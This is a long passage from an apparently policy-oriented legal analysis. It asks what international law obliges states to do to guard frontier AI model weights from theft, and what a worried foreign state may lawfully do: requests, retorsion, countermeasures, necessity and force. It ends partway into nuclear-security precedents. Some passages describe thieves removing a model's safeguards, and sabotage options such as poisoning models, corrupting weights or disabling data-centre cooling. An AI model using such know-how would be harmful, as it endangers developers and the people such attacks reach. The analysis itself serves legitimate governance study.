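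On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. In the Corfu Channel case (*Judgment of 9 April 1949*), the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's claim that Albania had connived with Yugoslavia to lay them, because so grave a charge needed more certain evidence. The judges still held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. They relied partly on a principle they regarded as already well recognised, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

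How the judges established Albania's knowledge matters to anyone accusing a state of something that happened inside its borders. They held that control over territory does not prove that a state knew what was going on there. But because that control prevents the victim from collecting direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences "leave no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and the nearest mine lay only 500 metres from its coast. The Court's experts tested whether minelaying could be noticed from the shore by sending out a motor ship without lights on a moonless night, and observers at a monastery on the coast saw and heard it clearly.

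In the Bosnia Genocide case of 2007, the Court considered how hard a state must try to prevent genocide. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The judges found that Serbia had not committed the genocide, but had done nothing to stop it despite having influence over the forces responsible and reason to see the danger. A state in that position must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent the genocide, but it does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people who would commit it. This duty came from the Genocide Convention, however, and the judges expressly did not decide whether states have a general duty to prevent wrongs by others.

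In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court found that Uruguay had breached a treaty duty by authorising two mills on the river it shares with Argentina without first informing the two countries' joint river commission. It also found that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The Court held that due diligence requires more than passing suitable rules. A state must also enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance", supervise both public and private operators, and have the risks assessed before a project that may seriously harm a neighbour goes ahead.

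### What a complaining state would have to show

Together, these cases suggest that a complaining government would have to show that the home state knew of a risk of serious harm, was able to act, and failed to take reasonable measures. A hypothetical private developer might have a model with dangerous skills in hacking or biology, and security that, like that reported at OpenAI and Anthropic, would keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence service.

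In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which restates much of this law, the International Court of Justice held that the more probable and the more serious the possible harm, the more a state has to do. A small chance that a thief uses a model to start an epidemic could therefore weigh as much as a large chance of ordinary fraud. But the complaining government has to show how much danger the poor security adds, which may be little if anybody can download a model nearly as capable. It would also lack an agreed body of science to rely on. The judges in the climate case could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and governments do not approve its findings in that way.

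The American government could hardly claim ignorance of the general weakness, since Anthropic has published a list of the attackers it does not claim to stop. But Albania's knowledge was more definite, because the minefield was already there, whereas Anthropic's list does not show that any particular attacker is preparing a theft. A complaining government can narrow this difference by warning the home state about a particular group and the weakness it means to exploit. After that, the home state cannot say it did not know, so a private warning has legal value even if the home state ignores it.

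Rich states are the most open to a claim that they could have done more, because the International Court of Justice expects more of a state with a developed economy and strong institutions. It expects any state to use readily available protective technology, with some allowance for cost. The United States can require companies to vet their staff and isolate their most sensitive systems, and can give them intelligence about who is trying to break in, but it cannot require protection that nobody can yet supply. A company based in one country may also run its model in data centres in several others. Due diligence applies to activity within a state's "jurisdiction or control", so a country that hosts the servers may have a duty of its own, though a small one if it has no say over the company's employees or software.

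Failure to take reasonable measures will usually be the hardest thing to prove. A successful theft does not prove it, because a state only has to try to prevent theft, and a poor rating on RAND's scale does not prove it either, because the scale binds no state. Under the 2025 opinion, however, non-binding standards and recommended technical practices can inform what due diligence requires, so a scale could acquire some legal weight if companies and government agencies came to use it routinely. The strongest case would be against a state that has no rules on weight security, or has rules but no agency that checks compliance. A state has probably met its duty if it set and enforced a sensible standard and an exceptionally skilled attacker still stole a model.

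The company and its government's agencies would hold most of the evidence. Under Corfu Channel, a complaining state can rely on indirect proof, but a redacted risk report and a newspaper's unnamed sources will seldom rule out reasonable doubt.

Timing is also a problem for a state that complains before any theft. In the Bosnia case the judges held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually happens, and the general law of state responsibility treats other duties to prevent an event in the same way. On that view the home state breaches nothing until someone has stolen the weights, or perhaps until someone has used them. The climate opinion helps the complaining state somewhat, because the judges held that the duty to act begins with the risk of future harm, and that a state can be responsible for a breach that causes no damage. Before any theft, then, a government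 can argue that the home state has failed to regulate, but not yet that it has failed to prevent the theft or use of the weights.

Corfu Channel is much more useful after a theft, because Albania's wrong was failing to warn others of a danger it knew about. A home state that learned that one of its companies had lost a dangerous model, and told nobody, would be in a similar position. Giving a warning takes little effort, and a government can demand one without having to establish how secure the company should have been. The International Court of Justice also held that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory, and cannot avoid doing so by simply replying that it knows nothing about the act. A foreign government that suspects a theft could ask for that explanation.

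### Physical harm and the intervening thief

The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of jurists that develops and codifies international law, wrote the fullest version of the duty to prevent harm across borders. Its articles on prevention cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in another state, including those with a low probability of disaster. Their procedure would suit a dispute over weights fairly well. The home state should authorise the activity in advance, assess the risk and notify the states likely to be harmed. If a state has not been notified but has reasonable grounds for concern, it may request notice, giving documented reasons. If the home state refuses, it must also document its reasons, and consult the other state if that state remains unsatisfied. The home state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but it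 must share what it can in good faith.

But the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a limit that the International Law Commission had already included in an earlier draft. A dam or a chemical plant can cause such harm, but copying a file has no physical effect on anyone abroad. The complaining state could answer that a blackout or an epidemic is physical enough, and that the Commission added the limit mainly to exclude harm from economic and monetary policy. That is a fair account of the limit's purpose, but the Commission still wanted a physical link between the activity and the harm, and here the harm depends on a thief's decision to attack.

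The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) by Pemmaraju, the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. They still have influence, and the judges in the climate case cited the Commission's commentary to explain why developed states must take more care.

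The involvement of a thief is a greater obstacle to finding such a duty than the wording of the articles. A state can still be responsible when someone else does the damage. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines that unknown people had laid, and Serbia for failing to prevent the genocide that Bosnian Serb soldiers committed at Srebrenica. In 1980 it also held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants who seized it. Of these cases, the embassy case is the closest to a duty to guard something against intruders. But Iran owed that protection under treaties that specifically mention embassies and diplomats, and no treaty specifically mentions model weights.

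Territory also complicates the comparison with Albania, because the British ships hit the mines in Albania's own waters. Someone who copies weights from a company in California, and then attacks a Brazilian hospital from servers in a third country, has not launched the attack from American territory. The weapon came from there, but the United States would be the first victim of the crime. Brazil would have to argue that a state must stop private owners from leaving dangerous things where criminals can take them. Many national laws on firearms and explosives contain such a rule, but between states, governments have mostly created such rules by treaty, for one dangerous material at a time. The thief's part would also complicate a claim for compensation, which requires a closer causal link than a finding of breach does.

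### Due diligence in cyberspace

Thieves will probably take weights through a computer network, so both sides would also argue about the law on cyber operations. States disagree on whether due diligence is binding in that area. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by independent experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats it as binding. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence not to let others use its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its control, for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

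Rule 7 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 gives the complaining state limited help because it concerns operations that are under way or about to be launched. The manual's experts rejected a duty to take general precautions against possible future attacks, and making companies guard their weights is such a precaution. If the experts are right, a state must act when it learns that hackers are using its networks against a foreign hospital, but it has no duty to keep hackers from getting a better tool beforehand.

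Governments are more divided than the experts were. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are among those that have described due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation, while the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that such a rule exists yet. In 2021 the United States wrote that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to support a general obligation of due diligence. Customary law forms from those two things, so an objection from the country with many of the leading developers matters. If Germany complained about an American company, the United States could point to its 2021 statement. That statement would also make it awkward for the United States to complain about a Chinese company, since it would be relying on a duty whose legal basis it has said it could not identify.

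States have found it easier to agree on non-binding norms. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, drew up eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by them. One is that a state should not knowingly allow others to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts using information technology. A later group explained in 2021 that a state that learns of such an act, or is warned of one in good faith, should take reasonable steps to deal with it but need not monitor everything on its networks. The norm applies poorly to weight theft because an "internationally wrongful act" is a breach of international law by a state, and a criminal gang's theft of a model may not be one.

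Under another of the norms, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques, which seems closer to the danger from stolen weights. It is doubtful, though, that a model with strong hacking ability is a malicious tool. The obvious examples are viruses and ready-made attack kits, which people build to do harm. A general model also answers letters and repairs software, and defenders can use its skill at finding flaws to fix them. But the norm exists to stop attack capability from spreading, and few people would object to calling a model malicious once a thief had trained away its refusals and used it to attack a bank.

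The term "malicious tool" is probably best read to include the attack programs a frontier model writes and any version of the model that someone has adapted specially for attacks, but not the model itself in its developer's hands. A wider reading would also cover open-weight models, and neither the United States nor China is likely to want that.

The norms also encourage states to report software vulnerabilities responsibly and share remedies. This would support a foreign central bank's request for a warning about vulnerable encryption, perhaps more directly than any norm supports a demand about weights. The norms would not allow a government to accuse another of breaking the law. But a state that has endorsed a norm will find it embarrassing to reject a request based on it, and judges could use the norms as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

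### Private companies and the climate opinion

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion is the complaining state's best recent authority on private companies. Some participants had argued that states are not responsible for greenhouse gases emitted by private companies. The Court replied that a state must regulate those companies and is responsible for its own failure to do so, even if the companies' conduct is not attributed to it. The state must also monitor compliance and enforce its rules effectively. On this reasoning, a home state could not dismiss a complaint about weights simply because the developer is a private business.

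The judges also held that states should not delay preventive action because the science is uncertain, and that many actors can create a risk together even when it is hard to say how much each contributed. Both points would support a duty to guard weights. If five companies hold similar models and nobody can predict which one a thief will rob, no home state could excuse itself by pointing to the other companies.

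The ICJ's climate opinion has great authority but is not binding. The General Assembly had asked about greenhouse gas emissions, and the judges based their answer on environmental treaties and custom. They set a stringent standard because the danger to the climate is "indisputably established", which is not true of the danger from stolen weights. They also gave every state a legal interest in the duty because the atmosphere and the high seas are common to all. A state that had suffered no harm itself would find it harder to complain about the security of a company's servers, which are not a shared resource. The opinion may also be more cautious about business than its admirers suggest. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025) finds that "at first blush it seems rather restrained" about the private sector, though still important for companies.

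The reasoning about private companies does not depend on greenhouse gases, though. The judges cited the Tehran embassy case for it as well as *Pulp Mills*. If a state has a duty to prevent a harm, it must regulate the private parties who could cause it. The opinion does not settle whether states have such a duty for harm done with stolen software.

### Must states already regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty to regulate AI now because of the risk that it could cause human extinction. They say little about theft, but their argument, if sound, could be adapted to stolen weights. It starts from the precautionary principle, which in the 1992 Rio Declaration means that a threat of serious or irreversible damage justifies cost-effective action before the science is certain. They argue that this has become a general principle of international law and has spread from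 the environment to public health and technology.

They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee applies the right to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including some that never materialise. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI without waiting for proof, because it might threaten life on the largest possible scale and scientists disagree about whether it will. Their most useful authority for weight security is the European Court's requirement that rules on a dangerous activity cover its "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision".

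The claim about precaution is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues fairly report the authorities against it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 1998 the organisation's Appellate Body had written that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge a weaker reading, on which precaution permits a state to regulate but does not oblige it to. The 2025 climate opinion uses precaution as a guide to due diligence, which supports their claim, but only for the environment. And in *Pulp Mills* the Court refused to let precaution reverse the burden of proof, so a government could not just allege that a developer was dangerous and leave the home state to disprove it.

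The right to life is much more firmly established in law, but it mainly protects people within a state's own jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues extend it to foreigners by citing the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024. Young people in Portugal had brought a climate case against their own country and 32 others, and the court declined to extend the other states' obligations to them.

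*Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a Human Rights Committee decision about islanders threatened by rising seas, also offers limited support. Druzin and colleagues cite it to show that a threat need not be imminent, and the Committee did consider harm ten to fifteen years away. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A developer's home state could similarly argue that it still has time to prevent a theft of weights.

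The argument is hardest to use against China and the United States, the two countries where it matters most. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States maintains that its obligations under that treaty stop at its own borders. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states without a treaty. That is widely accepted, but it does not settle what a state owes to people in other countries. They also value human rights law because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints. But neither China nor the United States allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee or accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a foreign government would probably have to make its case in diplomatic notes.

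Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form regulation should take, so a state could claim to satisfy a duty to regulate AI by testing models before release, without regulating how companies store them. To apply their argument to weight security, a foreign government would still have to show that theft from a particular developer could foreseeably lead to loss of life, and that the home state had left this risk unregulated. The demand it could best defend in law is therefore fairly modest: the home state should set some standard for guarding dangerous models, check that companies meet it, and warn other countries quickly if a model is stolen. The separate law of remedies determines what the foreign government may do if the home state refuses.

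## What pressure could another state lawfully apply?

Suppose State A's intelligence service learns that a criminal group is inside the network of a frontier developer in State B. The group is searching for the model weights but has not reached them yet. State A warns State B's government, naming the group and the accounts it has taken over, and State B does nothing.

Another state's options range from a polite request to a military strike, and the more forceful ones are harder to justify legally. The state needs no legal ground to complain or to stop doing business it never promised to do. It may break a promise to the developer's home state only in response to a prior breach by that state or in an emergency. It may use force only in response to an armed attack or with the authority of the UN Security Council.

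### Requests, criticism and retorsion

A can ask B for almost anything, whether or not B owes it. It can also criticise B in public, unless it has agreed to keep the matter confidential, but publicity may tip off the criminals and expose A's source.

A can also contact the developer directly. The company has a stronger interest than B's government in removing the intruders, and no general rule of international law stops a government from warning a foreign business. Skipping this step would weaken most of A's later claims, because harsher measures can generally be justified only if milder ones would not have worked.

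If B and the developer both ignore A, A can turn to retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts. The International Law Commission's commentary to its 2001 articles on state responsibility lists examples, including limits on diplomatic relations, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. A's motive is irrelevant so long as the act breaks no obligation that A owes to B. A could therefore refuse to sell AI chips to B's developer, shut its products out of A's market or deny visas to its staff, without proving that B did anything wrong.

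### Economic pressure and the Nicaragua judgment

Strong enough pressure can still break the rule of non-intervention, which protects each state's right to run its own affairs. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports. It had also ended economic aid in 1981, opposed loans to Nicaragua from international lenders, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent, and imposed a total trade embargo in May 1985.

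The Court held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on a matter that a sovereign state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. Support for the contras clearly met that test. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of the economic measures were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. The Court did not regard the measures as a breach of the rule.

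That ruling helps A, because a total embargo is far heavier than a refusal to sell chips to one company. But the judges gave almost no reasons on this point and ruled only on the measures before them. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration, which the Court used as evidence of customary law, forbids economic coercion aimed at making a state give up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Many developing countries take this to outlaw severe economic pressure, and large majorities in the General Assembly have repeatedly called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. A could refuse chips with some confidence, but would run a greater legal risk if it tried to wreck B's economy.

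A state is normally free to decide how to regulate its companies. But if B has a duty to act against a theft it knows about, it is not free to ignore the warning, and A can press it to comply without intervening in its affairs. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk. If they are right, B has even less freedom to decide.

The content of A's demand matters for the same reason. If A demands that B expel the intruders, it is asking for something close to what B may well have a duty to do. If A demanded that B close the developer down, it would be trying to direct B's economic policy, and if it demanded a copy of the model, it would be seeking an advantage for itself. Severe pressure to meet either of those demands would look much more like intervention.

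### Where trade agreements limit retorsion

An embargo that does not count as intervention can still break a treaty. The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States' 1985 embargo on Nicaragua breached the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation. The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect a party's essential security interests, but the court did not accept that the embargo was necessary. The United States had given notice to end the treaty when it declared the embargo, but the treaty remained in force during the notice period. A should therefore check its treaties with B before cutting off trade, and may have to wait for one to expire.

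World Trade Organization rules are a more common obstacle, because they generally forbid members from banning exports to one another or treating one member's goods worse than another's. Refusing to license chip exports to B would probably break these rules unless an exception applied. A private American company that chose on its own not to sell would not break them, because they bind only governments.

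A would rely on the exception for essential security interests, which covers, among other things, goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and action in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". Advanced chips have military uses, which helps A, but a criminal break-in at a private company does not clearly fit either category. The United States maintains that each state judges its own security needs. In 2019, however, a panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels can review whether an emergency exists. The practical risk to A is reduced because the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing.

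Refusing visas is easier to justify legally, since states have wide discretion over whom they admit. Pressure on third countries is harder to justify. If State A punished a company in State C for selling chips to State B's developer, State C could object that State A was regulating trade outside its own territory. Since 1996, European Union law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions of this kind.

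### Countermeasures

If retorsion fails, A might do something it has promised B not to do, such as suspending landing rights under an aviation treaty. This is called a countermeasure. The International Law Commission allows it only if B has injured A by breaching international law, and only to make B stop the breach and repair the damage, not to punish B.

Before taking countermeasures, A must call on B to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision to take them and offer to negotiate. A may skip the notice for urgent steps needed to preserve its rights, such as temporarily freezing assets that B could otherwise move out of reach. A must, as far as possible, choose measures that it can reverse, and it must end them once B complies. It must also suspend them if B's wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states. Countermeasures may not involve force,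 breach fundamental human rights or violate the protection of embassies and diplomats.

The measures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking account of the rights at stake. A 1978 arbitration arose after France stopped the airline Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded with an order against Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the American response, although it was rather more severe than France's action, because an important principle of aviation policy was at stake. The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case of 1997 arose after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube and Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river on its own territory. The International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

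A state responding to a breach does not have to act in the same field as the breach, though a related measure is easier to defend. For example, it could more safely suspend an agreement on technical cooperation in AI than one on medicines. Trade obligations need particular care, because members of the World Trade Organization must obtain its authorisation before they retaliate for a breach of its rules. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may suspend its obligations under those rules in response to a breach of other international law.

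A's greatest difficulty is proving that B has breached a duty. B ignored a specific warning, which is about the best evidence A could hope for. But nobody has stolen anything, so on the usual view B has not yet broken any duty to prevent theft. A could argue that B had a separate duty to respond to the warning, but if A acted on that argument and a tribunal rejected it, A would itself have broken the law. The International Law Commission warns that a state acting on its own assessment does so "at its own risk", and an honest mistake would not excuse A.

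A's allies can lawfully do even less. The Commission describes countermeasures by states that have not been injured as controversial, with little state practice to support them. In the Nicaragua case, the judges held that even if Nicaragua had wrongly helped rebels in El Salvador, only the states it harmed could have taken proportionate countermeasures. The United States, as a third state, could not take countermeasures, especially ones involving force.

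A's cyber agency might suggest entering the developer's network and locking out the criminals itself, which would be quicker. Many governments hold that such an intrusion can violate B's sovereignty, although the United Kingdom doubts that a specific rule forbids it. If the intrusion is unlawful, calling it a countermeasure would be a weak justification, because countermeasures are meant to make B do its duty and A would be doing B's job for it. A would have a better argument in an emergency.

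### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity can excuse A for breaking an international obligation even if B has done nothing wrong, so its conditions are strict. Article 25 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility requires A to meet all of them. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of B or of the international community. A cannot use the plea if the obligation itself rules out necessity or if A contributed substantially to the danger.

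The Torrey Canyon disaster shows what the drafters had in mind. In March 1967 a Liberian oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other attempts to contain the spill failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No state protested, although Britain offered no legal justification beyond stressing the extreme danger and saying it had tried everything else.

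If A breaks into the developer's network to lock out the criminals, it can easily show an essential interest, since its hospitals and power grid would qualify. The peril may also be grave if the model can do serious damage. But as long as theft is only a possibility, the peril is not imminent. The criminals still have to find the weights, copy them, get the model to work without its safeguards and then attack A. If each of those four steps had an even chance of success, an attack would have about a 6 percent chance of happening. No court uses a percentage threshold, but the Commission's commentary excludes a peril that is "merely apprehended or contingent".

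In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the Court held that a distant peril can still be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. Hungary had argued that the dams threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wildlife of the Danube. The Court accepted that a state can have an essential interest in its environment, but found that these dangers were too uncertain when Hungary stopped work in 1989. It also thought Hungary had other remedies, such as treating the water, even if they cost more. A's fear of theft is similarly uncertain.

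A would also struggle to show that breaking in was the only way. It could contact the developer, ask an ally to approach B, or repair the flaws in its own systems that it expects the criminals to exploit. If the criminals entered through a software flaw that A's spies had discovered and kept secret, B could argue that A had helped create the danger.

The balance of interests depends on what A does once it is inside the network. Disabling a few stolen accounts would do little harm to B. If A explored the rest of the network or copied the weights to keep them safe, B could say that A had committed the theft it claimed to be preventing. Necessity would excuse only what was strictly needed, for as long as it was needed, and A might still have to compensate the developer for any damage.

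### Action by the Security Council

The Security Council can do much more than A can alone. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order economic and other non-military measures under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on rules for conflict online, notes that the Article 39 threshold is lower than the one for self-defence. The Council need not wait for an armed attack or find that B has broken any law.

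The UN Security Council could treat a badly guarded model as a threat to the peace, as it did the spread of weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. It could in principle adopt a similar resolution on model weights, which would settle whether the developer's home state has a duty to protect them.

As permanent members of the Security Council, the United States and China can veto any measure against them, and most frontier developers are in one or the other. A resolution that bound every state equally might have a better chance than one aimed at a single country, but both governments would have to accept it for their own companies. The Council is a realistic forum mainly when B is a smaller state without a permanent member to protect it. Even when a veto is certain, A can ask for a meeting, where it can make its case in public and put pressure on B to explain itself.

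### Force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The only accepted exceptions are Security Council authorisation, B's consent, and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate.

Weak security falls far short of an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice counted only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, and held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support was not enough. If deliberately arming rebels does not qualify, then failing to stop criminals from stealing a model certainly does not. The Court was also reluctant to hold Nicaragua responsible for weapons that had crossed its territory to El Salvador, since limited traffic could have gone on without the government's knowledge. After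 A's warning, B cannot plead ignorance, but knowing about a theft does not make it an attack by B.

A might say it is acting before an attack happens. The classic test comes from the Caroline incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers reject any right to strike first, because Article 51 allows self-defence if an attack "occurs". The Court left the issue open in the Nicaragua case.

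The United States and the United Kingdom interpret imminence more loosely. They consider how likely and how serious an attack is, and whether the defender is likely to get another chance to stop it. Even on that view, A must face an attacker with a reasonably definite plan. A criminal group searching a server for something it might later use against somebody does not meet the test. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel said would one day produce weapons.

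The "unwilling or unable" doctrine seems at first to fit B's behaviour. Under it, a state may use force against an armed group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the group itself. The United States relied on it for its strikes in Syria in 2014. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, discusses it alongside two older approaches. One permits force only if the group's attack is legally attributable to the host state. The other relies on the UN's definition of aggression, which covers a state that sends an armed group or is substantially involved in its attack. B meets neither of these older tests because it has merely failed to act.

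Supporters of the doctrine argue that a state under attack should not have to wait because the attackers have found a weak or complacent host. Opponents reply that the Charter contains no such exception, and that powerful states would decide for themselves which weaker states had failed. This disagreement does not need to be resolved here, because even supporters require an actual or imminent armed attack by the group. B's inaction could explain why A has to deal with the attackers itself, but it would not justify force without such an attack.

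### How the law would class sabotage of a data centre

Sabotage is sometimes presented as a middle course between sanctions and war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes actions ranging from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for mutual sabotage includes corrupting model weights, interfering with the software that handles faulty chips, and undermining cooling or power. The legal consequences of these acts vary greatly, depending mainly on the damage they do.

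Spying on a data centre would break B's criminal law, but no general rule of international law forbids espionage in peacetime. Corrupting the weights or the training data goes further because it interferes with the developer's work. Many states would call it a violation of sovereignty, and B could call it unlawful intervention if A was trying to make B change its AI policy. Most lawyers would probably not call it a use of force if B's developer could restore the files from a backup.

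If A disabled the cooling system until the chips burned, the case for calling it force would be much stronger. The *Tallinn Manual* compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of an ordinary military one. Its experts agreed that Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, was a use of force, but disagreed on whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. A missile strike on the same building would be the clearest case of force, and would probably entitle B to defend itself.

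Damage to data alone is harder to classify as force. *Internet Attacks* took the view that the United States could lawfully respond with armed force if a state used computer viruses to destroy or badly damage the New York Stock Exchange. States still disagree on whether economic disruption without physical damage can count as force. If it can, wiping a developer's servers might count even if every machine still worked, and A would be taking a greater risk of lawful retaliation than it expected.

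Secrecy does not make sabotage lawful, and it makes two of A's possible defences, countermeasures and self-defence, harder to use. A state taking countermeasures normally has to announce them and offer to negotiate. A state acting in self-defence has to report to the Security Council immediately. In the Nicaragua case, the judges treated the absence of an American report as a sign that the United States might not have believed it was acting in self-defence. A would find it hard to send such a report while denying responsibility for the sabotage.

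Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could use the threat of a disabling attack as leverage to demand inspections. But the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening to use force is unlawful if the use of force itself would be. One state could therefore lawfully threaten to cut off another's supply of chips, but not to destroy a data centre.

### What changes as the theft proceeds

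The table shows A's options against B when theft is only feared, while the criminals are copying the weights, and after they have used the model to attack A. In each case, B still refuses to act.

| Measure | Theft only feared | Copying under way | Weights stolen and in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request or criticism | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Retorsion | Lawful unless a treaty forbids it | The same | The same, with a better chance of using a treaty's security exception |
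| Countermeasure | Very doubtful, as B may not have breached anything yet | Arguable if B knows and could stop it | Strongest, if A can show that B failed in a duty |
| Necessity | Fails because the peril is not imminent | Arguable for a brief, narrow intrusion | Arguable for stopping the attack, but not for punishing B |
| Force | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful against B for its weak security; possibly lawful against the attackers |

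Once the copying begins, A may have only hours to act. At one gigabit per second, sending three terabytes of weights would take nearly seven hours. That leaves no time for a long negotiation, so A could rely on the exception for urgent countermeasures. Its case for necessity is also stronger, because a theft of weights is permanent. If A had called B and the developer and neither had answered, A might reasonably claim that cutting the connection was the only way left to prevent the theft.

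Even then, A would have to show that the loss of the weights was itself a grave and imminent peril. This would be hard for a model that only slightly outperforms a free one. It would be easier if A had intercepted messages in which the criminals planned to attack A's hospitals as soon as they had the model. An intrusion that closed one connection would be easier to justify than one that shut down the whole data centre, which might also interrupt services that hospitals in B depend on.

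B arguably had a duty to prevent the theft, so once it has happened, A has a stronger claim that B breached that duty, particularly if A can prove what it told B and when. But pressure on B can no longer achieve what A originally wanted, because B cannot make the criminals give back every copy. A can still press B to investigate, warn other countries, share the developer's records and repair damage for which B is legally responsible.

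Suppose the criminals now run the stolen model on rented servers in State C and use it to shut down hospitals in A. A's most urgent demand is to C, which can disconnect the servers. C had no part in the developer's poor security, but if it learns of the attack and allows it to continue, A may also have a claim against C. If C could not act in time, necessity might excuse a limited operation by A to disable the servers.

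If the attack killed many people, some states would call it an armed attack, and A might claim a right to use force against the group responsible. A would still have to persuade other states that an attack by a private group can count as an armed attack under international law, and that C was unwilling or unable to stop the group. This claim would not justify bombing the developer in B, because the group already has its copy. Destroying the original would not defend anyone, and it might destroy the records A needs to understand what the group took.

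## How have states pressed one another over poorly guarded nuclear material?

The closest precedent for a dispute over model weights is the effort to secure other countries' nuclear material, which began in earnest when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Governments worried about another country's material mostly offered money and technical help. They made threats less often, usually in vague terms, and have never had to decide whether to carry one out, because no terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon.

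States most feared the theft of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Producing it takes a large industrial plant, but thieves would not need one. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) gives the amount needed for a bomb as 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 5 to 10 kilograms of plutonium. A country that guards its stock badly can therefore endanger others without meaning to.

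### Paying to secure the Soviet arsenal

In August 1991, Communist hardliners failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Sam Nunn, a visiting American senator, asked Gorbachev whether he had lost control of his nuclear forces during the coup, and got no answer. By Litwak's figures, the Soviet Union had about 35,000 nuclear weapons, 1,000 tons of highly enriched uranium and 100 tons of plutonium. Nunn and fellow senator Richard Lugar persuaded a reluctant Congress to pay for securing and dismantling them. President George H. W. Bush signed their bill two weeks before the Soviet Union broke up, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), a non-profit that Nunn later co-founded.

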